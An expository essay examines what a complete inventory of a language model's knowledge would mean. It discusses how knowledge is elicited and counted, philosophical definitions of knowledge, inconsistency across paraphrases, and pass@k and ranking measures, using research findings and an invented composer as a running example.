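# What a complete inventory of a language model's knowledge would mean

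## What a knowledge inventory is, and why a language model is not a database

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces text. Such models often answer questions about history, medicine, law and chemistry correctly, so it is natural to speak of what a model knows. A knowledge inventory would list everything a model knows. It consists of a list of items, a test for whether an item belongs on the list, and a claim that the list includes every item that passes the test.

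Training a model does not produce such a list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. According to *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophical study, researchers also have no clear definition of the kind of knowledge a model might acquire, or of when one should credit a model with it. Whether a complete inventory is possible therefore depends on what its maker decides to count as knowledge, and those decisions are hard to follow without some idea of how a model produces an answer.

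### How a model answers

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The weights usually stay the same after developers release the model.

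The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, give the usual training objective as making this sum as large as possible:

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token, given all the tokens before it. Training therefore raises the probability of whatever token came next in the text. If the training text contains the sentence "The president of the United States in 2024 is Biden", training raises the probability of "Biden" after the words before it. Facts get into the weights as a side effect of this training to predict text.

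To use the trained model, someone gives it a prompt, which is the text to continue. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is finished. The software can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

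When its output is sampled, a language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, since he was born in autumn.

### Prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning and probing

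Someone who wants to find out what a model knows can do four kinds of thing to it. Only fine-tuning changes the weights.

Prompting changes the text that the model continues. A prompt can reword a question, give examples of good answers, ask for reasoning before the answer, or contain the answer. The different input changes the probabilities the model computes for the next tokens, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers on its connections. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) therefore classifies the weights as part of the model and the prompt as outside it. The standing instructions that a company places before every conversation are also outside the model, though they are part of the larger system that the company sells.

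A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of work. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the term for everything in an agent that is fixed code or fixed text: the standing instructions, the code that passes the model's requests to tools, and the code that extracts a final answer from its output. A scaffold might send arithmetic to a calculator, or search a company's files and paste what it finds into the prompt. The model receives a tool's output as more text to continue. The weights again stay the same, but the answer may now depend on a document that was not in the model's training data.

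Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training, using far less data. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) gives hundreds to thousands of examples as typical, and describes the result as a completely new checkpoint, meaning a new saved set of weights. An inventory of the old checkpoint may therefore not be accurate for the new one. Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts. It can also teach a way of answering, such as following instructions, that makes facts the model had already learned easier to elicit.

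Probing bypasses the model's answers and examines its activations, the temporary values its units take on while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read information from those values, such as whether the input sentence is true. Training the probe does not change the model's weights. Belinkov, who reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that the researcher has to choose in advance which property to look for. This limits probing as a way to build an inventory, because a probe can confirm a suspicion about what is inside a model but cannot list things nobody had thought of. Barez and colleagues also caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

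### What a database has that a model lacks

A database of facts holds records. Wikidata, a large public one, stores them as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Anyone can list the records, count them, and look up whether a particular fact is among them.

The idea of treating a language model as a knowledge base goes back to Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They compared a database query, (Dante, born-in, X), to a sentence about Dante's birth with the place left blank for a model to fill in. They saw advantages in using a model, since nobody has to design a set of relations beforehand or label data by hand, and it accepts any question that can be put in words.

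*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) examines what is lost when a language model replaces a database. Its examples come from GPT-3, and though that model's particular mistakes matter little now, the examples show the form that a model's answers take. GPT-3 gave London a probability of 83% as Alan Turing's birthplace. For the citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who is a citizen of France and the United States, it gave France 67%, Canada 26% and the United States a very low probability. Wikidata listed only France, which was incomplete but not wrong, and anyone could see exactly what it contained.

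Gaps also look different in the two cases. Turing never married, and Wikidata has a record for precisely that: spouse, no value. GPT-3, given the words "Alan Turing married", put a "Sara Lavington" first at 21%. A database can return nothing when it has nothing. A model that has no fact to offer still assigns probabilities to every possible continuation, and some name comes out on top. (A model can of course learn to continue with "I don't know", but that too is a continuation with a probability.)

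Anyone who has the file of a model's weights can print it, but the result would be billions of numbers, none of them labelled "Turing's birthplace". Researchers have still found places in networks that correspond to particular facts, and have changed a model's answers by editing them. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes two competing hypotheses about where knowledge is stored, one that it sits in separate regions of the network and another that it lies in the connections among many components. Either way, a researcher who wants to find a fact in the weights generally starts with a question about that fact and watches what the network does with it.

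Razniewski and colleagues concluded from this that nobody can enumerate the knowledge stored in a language model. How far that conclusion applies depends on what the enumeration is supposed to contain.

### What "complete inventory" could mean

An inventory needs items, a test for membership, and grounds for saying that nothing is missing. Much research on models supplies only the first two. Wang and colleagues, for example, treat knowledge as a set K of separate pieces. They remove the key word from a statement of each piece and say that the model has mastered the piece if it fills the gap with any of a set of acceptable answers ("Biden", "Joe Biden"). This test is usable for any piece that someone has already identified, but it doesn't provide a way to find the pieces or to tell when the list is complete.

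To call an inventory complete, we would need grounds for believing that it covers all of the model's knowledge, not every fact about the world. A full printout of Wikidata is a complete inventory of Wikidata even though Wikidata lacks one of LeCun's citizenships. Similarly, a complete inventory of a poorly informed model could be short.

Even with those requirements, "complete inventory" can mean three things. An invented example helps distinguish them. Marta Ruehl, a composer born in 1874, appears in a few of a model's training texts.

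On one reading, the inventory is a list of stored facts that the model learned from training text stating them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowing a fact from memorizing a sentence. A model knows that Paris is the capital of France if it can use that information in other contexts, not just reproduce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" word for word. Printing the training data would not produce this inventory, because a model does not retain every fact in the data. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on errors after the main stage of training. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

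The inventory could also mean a list of everything the model could answer correctly. That list would include Ruehl's birth year, but also whether she was alive in 1900, which of two composers was older, and how old she was when a given opera opened, even if the answers never appeared in any text. Its contents would depend on which questions one chooses to include.

The remaining reading replaces the list of facts with a description of how the model's behaviour depends on what people do to it. An entry might record that the model gives the right year in three samples out of ten when asked only the bare question about Ruehl, in six when the prompt also names her home town, and nearly always when it has a search tool. Each entry pairs a treatment with a result, and 1874 appears only as one of the results.

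### Five decisions behind any count

Elicitation is anything people do to get a model to show what it knows or can do, from rewording a question to further training. The elicitation conditions of a test are the prompt, the number of samples, the length of reasoning, the tools and the added training that the test allows. With these terms, the maker of an inventory has five decisions to take:

1. what counts as an item, and what test it has to pass;
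2. which elicitation conditions to allow;
3. how to treat information that the elicitation itself adds;
4. whether facts that the model can only derive belong on the list;
5. what would show that the list is complete.

Suppose we ask the model what year Marta Ruehl was born, and it gives 1878 a probability of 40%, gives 1874 a probability of 30%, and spreads the rest over other years. How many items about her birth belong in the inventory?

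If the only item is the triple (Marta Ruehl, birth year, 1874) and the test is whether the model's most probable answer is correct, the model fails and the count is zero. The model passes on the item "Marta Ruehl was born in the 1870s", because at least 70% of its probability falls in that decade. An inventory that includes both items would therefore count one out of two. The wording of the test can matter as much as how specific the item is. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) observe that a model may complete one sentence about Germany's capital with Berlin and a paraphrase of it with Hamburg, and they ask whether knowing the fact should require getting every paraphrase right.

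Even with the triple as the item, the count depends on the test conditions. With ten independent samples, the chance that 1874 turns up at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so a test that accepts one correct answer in ten will very probably count the fact as known. A scaffold that takes a great many samples and returns the most common answer will return 1878, and the count goes back to zero. Published definitions differ on which conditions to use. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) counts a triple as known if at least one context placed before the question leads the model to the right answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which a model ranks the correct answer above every wrong candidate but fails to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

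Elicitation can also supply the knowledge it is meant to detect. If the prompt includes a concert programme from 1924 that celebrates Ruehl's fiftieth birthday, the model may well answer 1874. It may also do so after a web search or after fine-tuning on her biography. Most people would hesitate to credit the original model with that answer. The definition in *From Parameters to Prompts* excludes the most obvious case by not allowing the added context to contain the answer itself. A prompt that mentions only her home town is harder to classify. It states no date, but it might make the model favor 1874 over 1878, and people compiling an inventory could disagree about whether it was a reminder or a hint.

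Suppose instead that no training text gives the birth year, but one obituary says she died in 1931 on her fifty-seventh birthday. A model that answers 1874 has derived the year by subtraction. The year would appear on a list of the model's correct answers but not on a list of its stored facts. An inventory that counts derived facts would also include whatever follows from the year, such as that she was born before 1900, turned thirty in 1904, and was older than anyone born in 1880. It is not obvious where to stop. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, held that knowledge cannot be written out as a finite list.

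All of these counts began with someone who already had Ruehl's name. An inventory-maker who tests 10,000 people and finds 6,200 correct birth years has learned nothing about what the model knows of anyone else. A crawl, which questions the model repeatedly and uses the names in each answer to form the next questions, can find people the inventory-maker had never heard of, but it will miss Ruehl if no answer mentions her. A printout of a database would include her row whether or not anyone had thought to ask about her. For a model, the inventory-maker can set the range beforehand, such as every person with an entry in a certain encyclopedia, and claim completeness only within it. Any wider claim needs an estimate of how many names the questions missed.

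## Choosing what counts as one item and when the model knows it

The maker of an inventory has to decide what counts as one item before looking for gaps. "Paris is France's capital" and "France's capital is Paris" are two sentences, but they express one proposition because they mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss". The two Paris sentences also make one triple, (France, capital, Paris), unless the database holds the reverse as well, (Paris, capital of, France). Someone who counts questions has two items, since "What is the capital of France?" and "Which country has Paris as its capital?" have different answers, and a model might get only one of them right.

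### Triples, propositions and questions

Triples are convenient for researchers because databases contain many of them and a model can be asked to fill in a missing part. Petroni and colleagues, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, took facts from 41 Wikidata relations and asked models only for the object. They did not ask for the relation, partly because it can be worded in many ways and it is unclear which wording should count as correct.

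Relations with several right answers cause a different difficulty. Greece borders Albania, North Macedonia, Bulgaria and Turkey. That makes four triples but only one question, so a model that names only three of the neighbours gets either three items out of four or none out of one, depending on which we count. Some of what people call knowledge also fits badly into triples. "Most mammals bear live young" is true and useful, but a triple such as (mammal, gives birth to, live young) loses the word "most".

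Counting propositions avoids counting paraphrases twice, but someone has to decide which sentences mean the same thing. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), the instructions for writing paraphrases require every version to share a single central proposition and be true in the same circumstances. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) accepted a looser standard in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Their wordings for birthplace include both "was born in" and "is native to", which a strict reader could take to mean different things.

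A single entry for a proposition can also hide differences between languages. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports that two multilingual models were about as consistent across English paraphrases as an English-only model, but considerably less consistent in other languages. An inventory of sentences would show these differences, but it would be far longer, since Elazar and colleagues collected almost nine wordings per relation on average in English alone.

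### Skills

All of these items are things a model might know to be the case. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished this kind of knowledge, "knowing that", from "knowing how" to do something. The five definitions that Fierro and colleagues examine, discussed below, cover only "knowing that".

A skill is hard to write down as a list of facts. Suppose a model can multiply any two three-digit numbers. There are 900 such numbers, so an inventory of facts would need 810,000 entries to cover this one skill, and they still wouldn't cover four-digit numbers. Neither this list nor a list of the rules of long multiplication would show whether the model can multiply. A model may recite the rules correctly and get the products wrong, or get the products right and describe a method it doesn't use.

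People, too, can have skills that they cannot put into words or that contradict what they say. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes a driver who knows when and how far to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but cannot explain it. He also describes Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and will agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly treats a word such as "anarquista" as masculine when it refers to a man. An inventory of what Ellen says would include the false rule but miss the skill that contradicts it, which would appear only in an inventory of what she can do.

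An inventory can include skills if each entry names a kind of task and the model's success rate on a sample of it. We still have to choose how broad each skill should be, because "arithmetic", "multiplication" and "multiplying three-digit numbers" are all reasonable entries, and a model that can multiply three-digit numbers may not be able to do arithmetic in general. A list of skills is shorter than a list of facts mainly because each entry covers many untested cases.

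### One wording, any wording or every wording

The usual test of whether a model knows a triple, from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turns the triple into a sentence with a blank and counts it as known if the model fills the blank correctly. Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence pattern by hand for each relation. The best model in their study was the large version of BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. On the Wikidata facts, it put the right word first 32% of the time, averaged over relations. It did much better on relations with one answer per subject and one subject per answer, such as capitals (74.5%), than on relations with many of each (24.3%). The right word was among its top ten about 60% of the time, so a test that accepted lower-ranked answers would count more triples as known.

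Petroni and colleagues knew that other sentence patterns would give other results, and argued that a single pattern therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared the model to a database, which also returns nothing if the user asks for "is-working-for" when the relation is called "works-for". But models can also fill the blank correctly by luck, which weakens the argument. A program that ignored the subject and always gave the most common object for the relation scored 22% on the same facts, so BERT may have gotten some answers right just by knowing which objects are common.

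Elazar and colleagues measured how much the wording mattered. They assembled 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, checked that people regarded the patterns for each relation as paraphrases, and filled them with subjects from Wikidata. They made the task easier by limiting the model's choice to plausible objects, such as the names of cities for a birthplace. BERT's answers still varied. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar and a third wording with Luxembourg.

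This gives three measures of how much the large BERT model knew. Averaged over relations, it answered at least one wording correctly for 65.7% of the facts, the standard wording for 48.1%, and every wording for 29.5%. Even the strictest figure needs some caution, because answering every wording correctly rules out sensitivity to wording but not a stable guess. The program that always gives the most common object never changes its answer when the wording changes, and it got 23.1% of the facts right in every wording.

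Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, the most capable being GPT-4.1, which is well behind the strongest models of 2026. They had another model paraphrase benchmark questions and discarded any paraphrase that stayed too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks for sameness of meaning. Human judges agreed 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark, that the remaining pairs had the same meaning. They also turned off random sampling, so that differences in the answers came from the wording.

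On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording. Scoring each question by the most common verdict across all its paraphrases gave 38.4%. But the two methods gave different verdicts for 14% of the questions, and for 30% the paraphrases received conflicting verdicts. Two inventories of the same model could therefore be about the same length and still disagree about many entries.

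Some of this conflict has little to do with knowledge. Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model counts as inconsistent if it answers one paraphrase wrongly and says "I don't know" to another. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 had conflicting verdicts on 47% of SimpleQA questions but got only about 1% of them right, so most of its conflicts were probably between wrong answers and "I don't know". School mathematics problems are a clearer case because they were graded only as right or wrong. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of them in the original wording, but for 15% it was right on some paraphrases and wrong on others. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

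Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to at least one paraphrase of a question as a sign of "latent" knowledge, and correct answers to all of them as reliable knowledge. Both measures depend on how many paraphrases the researcher writes, because each new one can only raise the share of questions that a model gets right at least once and only lower the share it gets right every time. As with repeated samples, a model guessing at ten paraphrases of a yes-or-no question would almost certainly be right at least once.

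Researchers can measure a model's consistency without deciding whether it knows each fact. *RoParQ* (2025) computes how far a model's accuracy on a question spreads over three paraphrases, averages the spread, and converts it to a score that rises by one each time the average spread halves. According to *Hallucination-R1* (2026), it is inherently difficult to decide directly whether a model knows a fact, and inconsistency across paraphrases is a practical sign that its knowledge of the fact is unstable. Such measures are sensible for comparing models, but someone compiling an inventory still has to decide whether to include each fact.

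### Five definitions from philosophy

A model can answer every paraphrase correctly and still contradict the fact elsewhere, or have reached it by luck. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, several of which try to exclude such cases, and worked out what each would require of a language model. Four of them build on belief. A model believes a proposition, in their sense, if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives, for instance in Berlin compared with other cities as the capital of Germany. (The plain probability of the sentence would not do, because models give a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence.)

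Two of the definitions judge a belief by what follows from it. One, based on a view from J. L. Austin, defines knowledge as a true belief that leads to other correct and relevant assertions. For example, a model that knows which team Lionel Messi plays for should usually also get his league and country of residence right. The formal version of this definition suggests 95% as the threshold for "usually". Crispin Sartwell's definition requires only true belief, but it is stricter because it counts something as a belief only if the model also believes everything that logically follows from it and believes nothing that implies it is false. A lucky guess doesn't qualify because the model lacks these related beliefs.

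They tried these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also said that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore fails Sartwell's test. It passes Austin's, on their reading, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals. The stricter verdict seems harsh, since plenty of people who would say offhand that mammals don't lay eggs know perfectly well what a platypus is. It is also impossible to check everything that follows from a proposition, so in practice Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a sample. (Whether a model believes consequences it has never been asked about is a separate question, to which a later section turns.)

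The traditional definition instead says that knowledge is justified true belief. The idea that knowledge needs some justification goes back at least to Plato. For a model, the justification could be a training document that states the fact, or a chain of reasoning that leads to it. When researchers asked Llama-3 to explain step by step why platypuses are mammals, it listed the features of mammals, noted that platypuses have most of them, and drew the right conclusion. They counted this as knowledge, provided someone verifies the steps. However, the explanation a model writes on request may not describe how it reached its original answer.

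A justified belief can be true by luck. Fierro and colleagues give an example in the style of the philosopher Edmund Gettier. John sees a dog in a field and mistakes it for a sheep, while a real sheep stands out of sight behind it. He has a reason to believe there is a sheep in the field, and he is right, but only by luck. Linda Zagzebski's definition of knowledge tries to exclude such luck by requiring that the belief come from an intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth, and be true for that reason. To apply this to a model, a researcher would need evidence about what caused an answer, for example that the model recalled the fact and did not guess it, or that it can tell reliable training text from unreliable. Fierro and colleagues describe how to test for this as an open question.

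The remaining definition comes from Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge is basic and cannot be analysed into belief plus something else. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to language models by saying that a model knows a proposition if the proposition is in its "knowledge bank". This definition would suit an inventory best, because a complete inventory would be a list of everything in the bank, but they knew of nobody who had identified such a component in a language model. The alternative is to say that a model knows whatever it outputs, which would also include its mistakes in the inventory, and they advise against it.

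They also asked 105 people to rate their agreement with statements of the five definitions on a scale from 1 to 5. About 50% of the respondents called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists, or roughly 53 and 38 people. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

| Knowledge is… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| true belief (Sartwell) | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
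| justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| basic, unanalysable (Williamson) | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| belief from intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that helps prediction (Austin) | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Both groups tended to accept justified true belief and virtue, the definitions that require evidence about where an answer came from. Most research on models' knowledge checks only the answers, which fits Sartwell's or Austin's definition loosely at best. The survey was small, though, and its wording may have affected the results. For brevity, it left out the demanding notion of belief that Sartwell's definition relies on, and the word "useful" in the statement of Austin's view may have discouraged some people from accepting it.

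Fierro and colleagues asked philosophers and computer scientists whether language models have knowledge now. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. In both groups, more people thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). These answers date from 2024 or earlier, and people might respond differently after using more recent models.

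### Stored contents and patterns of response

The choice of definition reflects a disagreement about what a belief is. On the representational account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the majority view among philosophers of mind, to believe something is to have a representation of it in one's head that plays the right role in thought and action. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that stores a sentence in its machine language meaning "the chemical formula for water is H2O", then retrieves it to answer when someone asks what water consists of. Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that such sentences are stored in a "belief box".

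On the dispositional account, whether someone believes something depends on how they tend to respond, and what is inside them matters only because it produces those responses. The same entry describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. If he files returns on time and follows the scoring, it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head.

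Schwitzgebel illustrates the dispositional account with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief will tend to say so when asked, look in the fridge when she wants a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, be surprised to find none, and conclude that there is something in the fridge. He notes that the list could go on indefinitely. No single response is necessary or sufficient for having the belief, and each is expected only if nothing interferes. A man who is stingy with his beer may deny having any even though he believes it is there. Similarly, when a model refuses to state a lethal dose because its developers trained it to refuse, the refusal does not show that it lacks the information.

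His account doesn't fully apply to language models, because he gives conscious experience a central place on the list. He means that the believer feels surprised, and doesn't just act surprised. The parts about what someone says, does and concludes apply more easily.

The pattern can also be incomplete. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her friends, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel argues that she neither simply believes that her son smokes nor simply fails to believe it. This differs from being 60% confident, as one might be about an election, because she is sure of one thing in some situations and sure of the opposite in others. He holds that once someone has described how she responds in each situation, there is no further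 fact about what she really believes.

A model that answers Amsterdam to one wording of a question and Madagascar to another looks rather like Geraldine. A supporter of the representational account can reply that the model has the fact but does not always retrieve it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a version of the account in which a mind stores beliefs in separate fragments. It may hold several copies of the same belief, and changing one need not change the others. One wording of a question might then lead the model to the fragment with the right answer, while another might not.

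Looking inside a model has not settled the matter. Elazar and colleagues examined how BERT encoded sentences about capitals and other relations. If it had encoded mainly the fact, sentences about the same country should have had similar encodings, but the encodings mostly grouped by wording. In all but one version of the model, the strength of this grouping had almost no connection with how consistent the answers were, so the grouping does not explain the inconsistency.

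An inventory would record different things under the two accounts. On the representational account, it would list stored contents, each either present or absent, perhaps with a note on how easily a question retrieves them. These contents need not be sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think of mental representations as more like maps. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from the coast and the river, and the direction of every path to it, all at once. If a model stored facts this way, it would be hard to say how many facts it held about the mountain.

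A dispositional inventory would record the questions asked about each subject, the conditions, and the model's answers, without resolving conflicting answers. It would also have to specify which questions it covers, because no list of responses can be complete. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson held the related view that two incompatible sets of beliefs may fit someone's behaviour equally well, with no fact about which is right. If that applies to a model, two different inventories of its beliefs could be equally correct.

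Both accounts allow for false beliefs. BERT filled in Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show, even though the product's name contains the right answer. Any definition of knowledge that requires truth excludes this mistake from the inventory, but anyone who wants to predict the model's output needs it as much as the correct facts. The practical solution is to record it as a belief and mark it false, ideally citing the reference used to judge it, since databases are sometimes wrong or incomplete.

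Some of the large BERT model's wrong answers were stable enough to look like false beliefs, while others changed with the phrasing and seem closer to guesses. For facts it got wrong in every wording, two wordings produced the same answer 48% of the time, compared with 65% for facts it got right at least once.

### Seven right answers out of ten

Suppose Marta Ruehl, the invented composer from the previous section, was born in Graz. Someone asks a model for her birthplace in ten wordings, with random sampling turned off. It answers Graz seven times, Vienna twice and Linz once. The table shows whether the model counts as knowing her birthplace under each test, if we take every answer at face value.

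| Test | Does the model know she was born in Graz? |
|---|---|
| One fixed wording | Yes, if it is one of the seven |
| Right at least once | Yes |
| Most common answer | Yes |
| Right every time | No |
| Helps prediction (Austin) | No, if the paraphrases count as consequences, since 70% is below 95% |
| True belief (Sartwell) | No, if the answers "Vienna" and "Linz" count as beliefs |
| Justified true belief | Undecided without a source or reasoning that someone has checked |
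| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | Undecided without evidence that it recalled the answer |
| Knowledge bank (Williamson) | Undecided until someone finds the bank |

Elazar and colleagues measure consistency as the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer, which doesn't settle whether the model knows the fact. Ten wordings make 45 pairs. The seven Graz answers agree with one another in 21 pairs and the two Vienna answers in one, so the model is consistent in 22 of 45 pairs, or 49%. On the representational account, the fact is either stored or not, and seven right answers are decent evidence that it is. On Schwitzgebel's account, this is an in-between case, and the entry should list all ten wordings with their answers.

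The strength of the evidence depends on the city as well as the count. A model that knew only that Ruehl was an Austrian composer might well guess Vienna, but it would be much less likely to guess Graz seven times out of ten. If she had been born in Vienna, seven correct answers out of ten would be weaker evidence that the model had learned anything about her in particular.

Out of 1,000 facts like this one, an inventory would list all 1,000 if one right answer is enough, about 700 if its maker tests each fact with one randomly chosen wording, and none if the model must answer every wording correctly.

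## How prompts, repeated attempts and tools change the answer

Testers can reword a question, ask it more than once, let the model reason before it answers, put examples in the prompt, or give the model tools and a memory, all without changing its weights. What the model has learned stays the same, so if two such tests give different results, the difference comes from the conditions or from chance.

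### Repeated attempts

If a model answers correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it answers correctly at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a small model gives 1874 as Marta Ruehl's birth year with probability 0.001.

| Attempts (n) | Chance that 1874 appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 32 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
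| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If we say the model knows the year once 1874 is more likely than not to have appeared at least once, then it knows the year only from the 693rd attempt on. This is odd, because the model doesn't change between attempts.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that the chance approaches 100% for any p above zero as the number of attempts grows. Models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts a model would produce nearly every answer, right or wrong. If 1784 has probability 0.001 as well, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly turn up both years, and we can't tell from the test which of them the model knows.

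Researchers call the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts "pass@k". To estimate it for one question, they usually generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out how many groups of k answers would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If one of eight answers is correct and k is 4, there are 70 possible groups of four. The correct answer is missing from 35 of them, so the estimate is 50%.

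Studies set very different limits on the number of attempts. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, stops at eight to limit computation. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by accident. Both also sample only from the most probable tokens, so some answers can never appear, however many attempts are made. These reasons are sensible for comparing models, but they don't identify a number of attempts at which a model starts to know something. The results don't suggest such a number either. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fits smooth curves to the share of problems that models solve at least once as attempts increase, and finds that models from the same family need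 roughly the same multiple of attempts to raise that share from one level to another.

Guessing makes the problem worse when there are few possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and it solved all of them within 8,192 attempts. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random would have a 97% chance of solving any given problem within 100 attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its comparison for this reason.

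Dragoi and colleagues propose setting a reliability threshold and measuring the share of problems that a model gets right in at least that fraction of its attempts. They compare two imaginary models. The first solves every problem half the time, and the second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both are right on 50% of single attempts. With many attempts, the first model solves nearly every problem at least once, while the second still solves only half. At a threshold of 80%, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%.

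They also show how the two measures relate:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ

Pass@k is an average of the results at every reliability threshold, with more weight on the lowest thresholds as k grows. With 100 attempts, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 5%, so a pass@100 score contains almost no information about whether a model is usually right. The choice of threshold can greatly change the result. On five kinds of mathematics problem, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 15% at a threshold of 20% and only 1% at a threshold of 80%. A threshold is a better basis for an inventory than a count of attempts because it rules out most lucky guesses, but whoever makes the inventory still has to choose the threshold.

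### Producing an answer and picking it out

A model that gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts is not much use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. *Inside-Out* tests separately whether a model can produce the right answer and whether it can pick it out. The researchers put about 1,700 questions to each of three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked whom a person had married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, and who wrote a book. The answers are hard to guess, and each question has only one. For each question, the researchers generated 1,000 answers and had another model grade them.

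On average, the 1,000 answers included a correct one for 44% of the questions. The most common answer was right for only 22%, barely better than the 21% that the models achieved by always choosing the most probable next token. So the most common answer was wrong for about half of the questions that a model got right at least once.

The study defines knowledge as the ability to rank answers. A scoring method gives each candidate answer a number. We then take every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

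K = (pairs with the correct answer scored higher) / (all pairs)

If the question has several wordings, K is the average over them. A K of 1 means the model fully knows the fact under that scoring method.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for Ruehl's birthplace: "Graz" 0.45, "Vienna" 0.25, "Graz, Austria" 0.15, "Linz" 0.10 and "Salzburg" 0.05. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives six pairs. "Graz" scores higher than all three incorrect answers. "Graz, Austria" scores higher than "Linz" and "Salzburg" but lower than "Vienna". Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83. By this measure, the model's knowledge is incomplete even though its most probable answer is correct.

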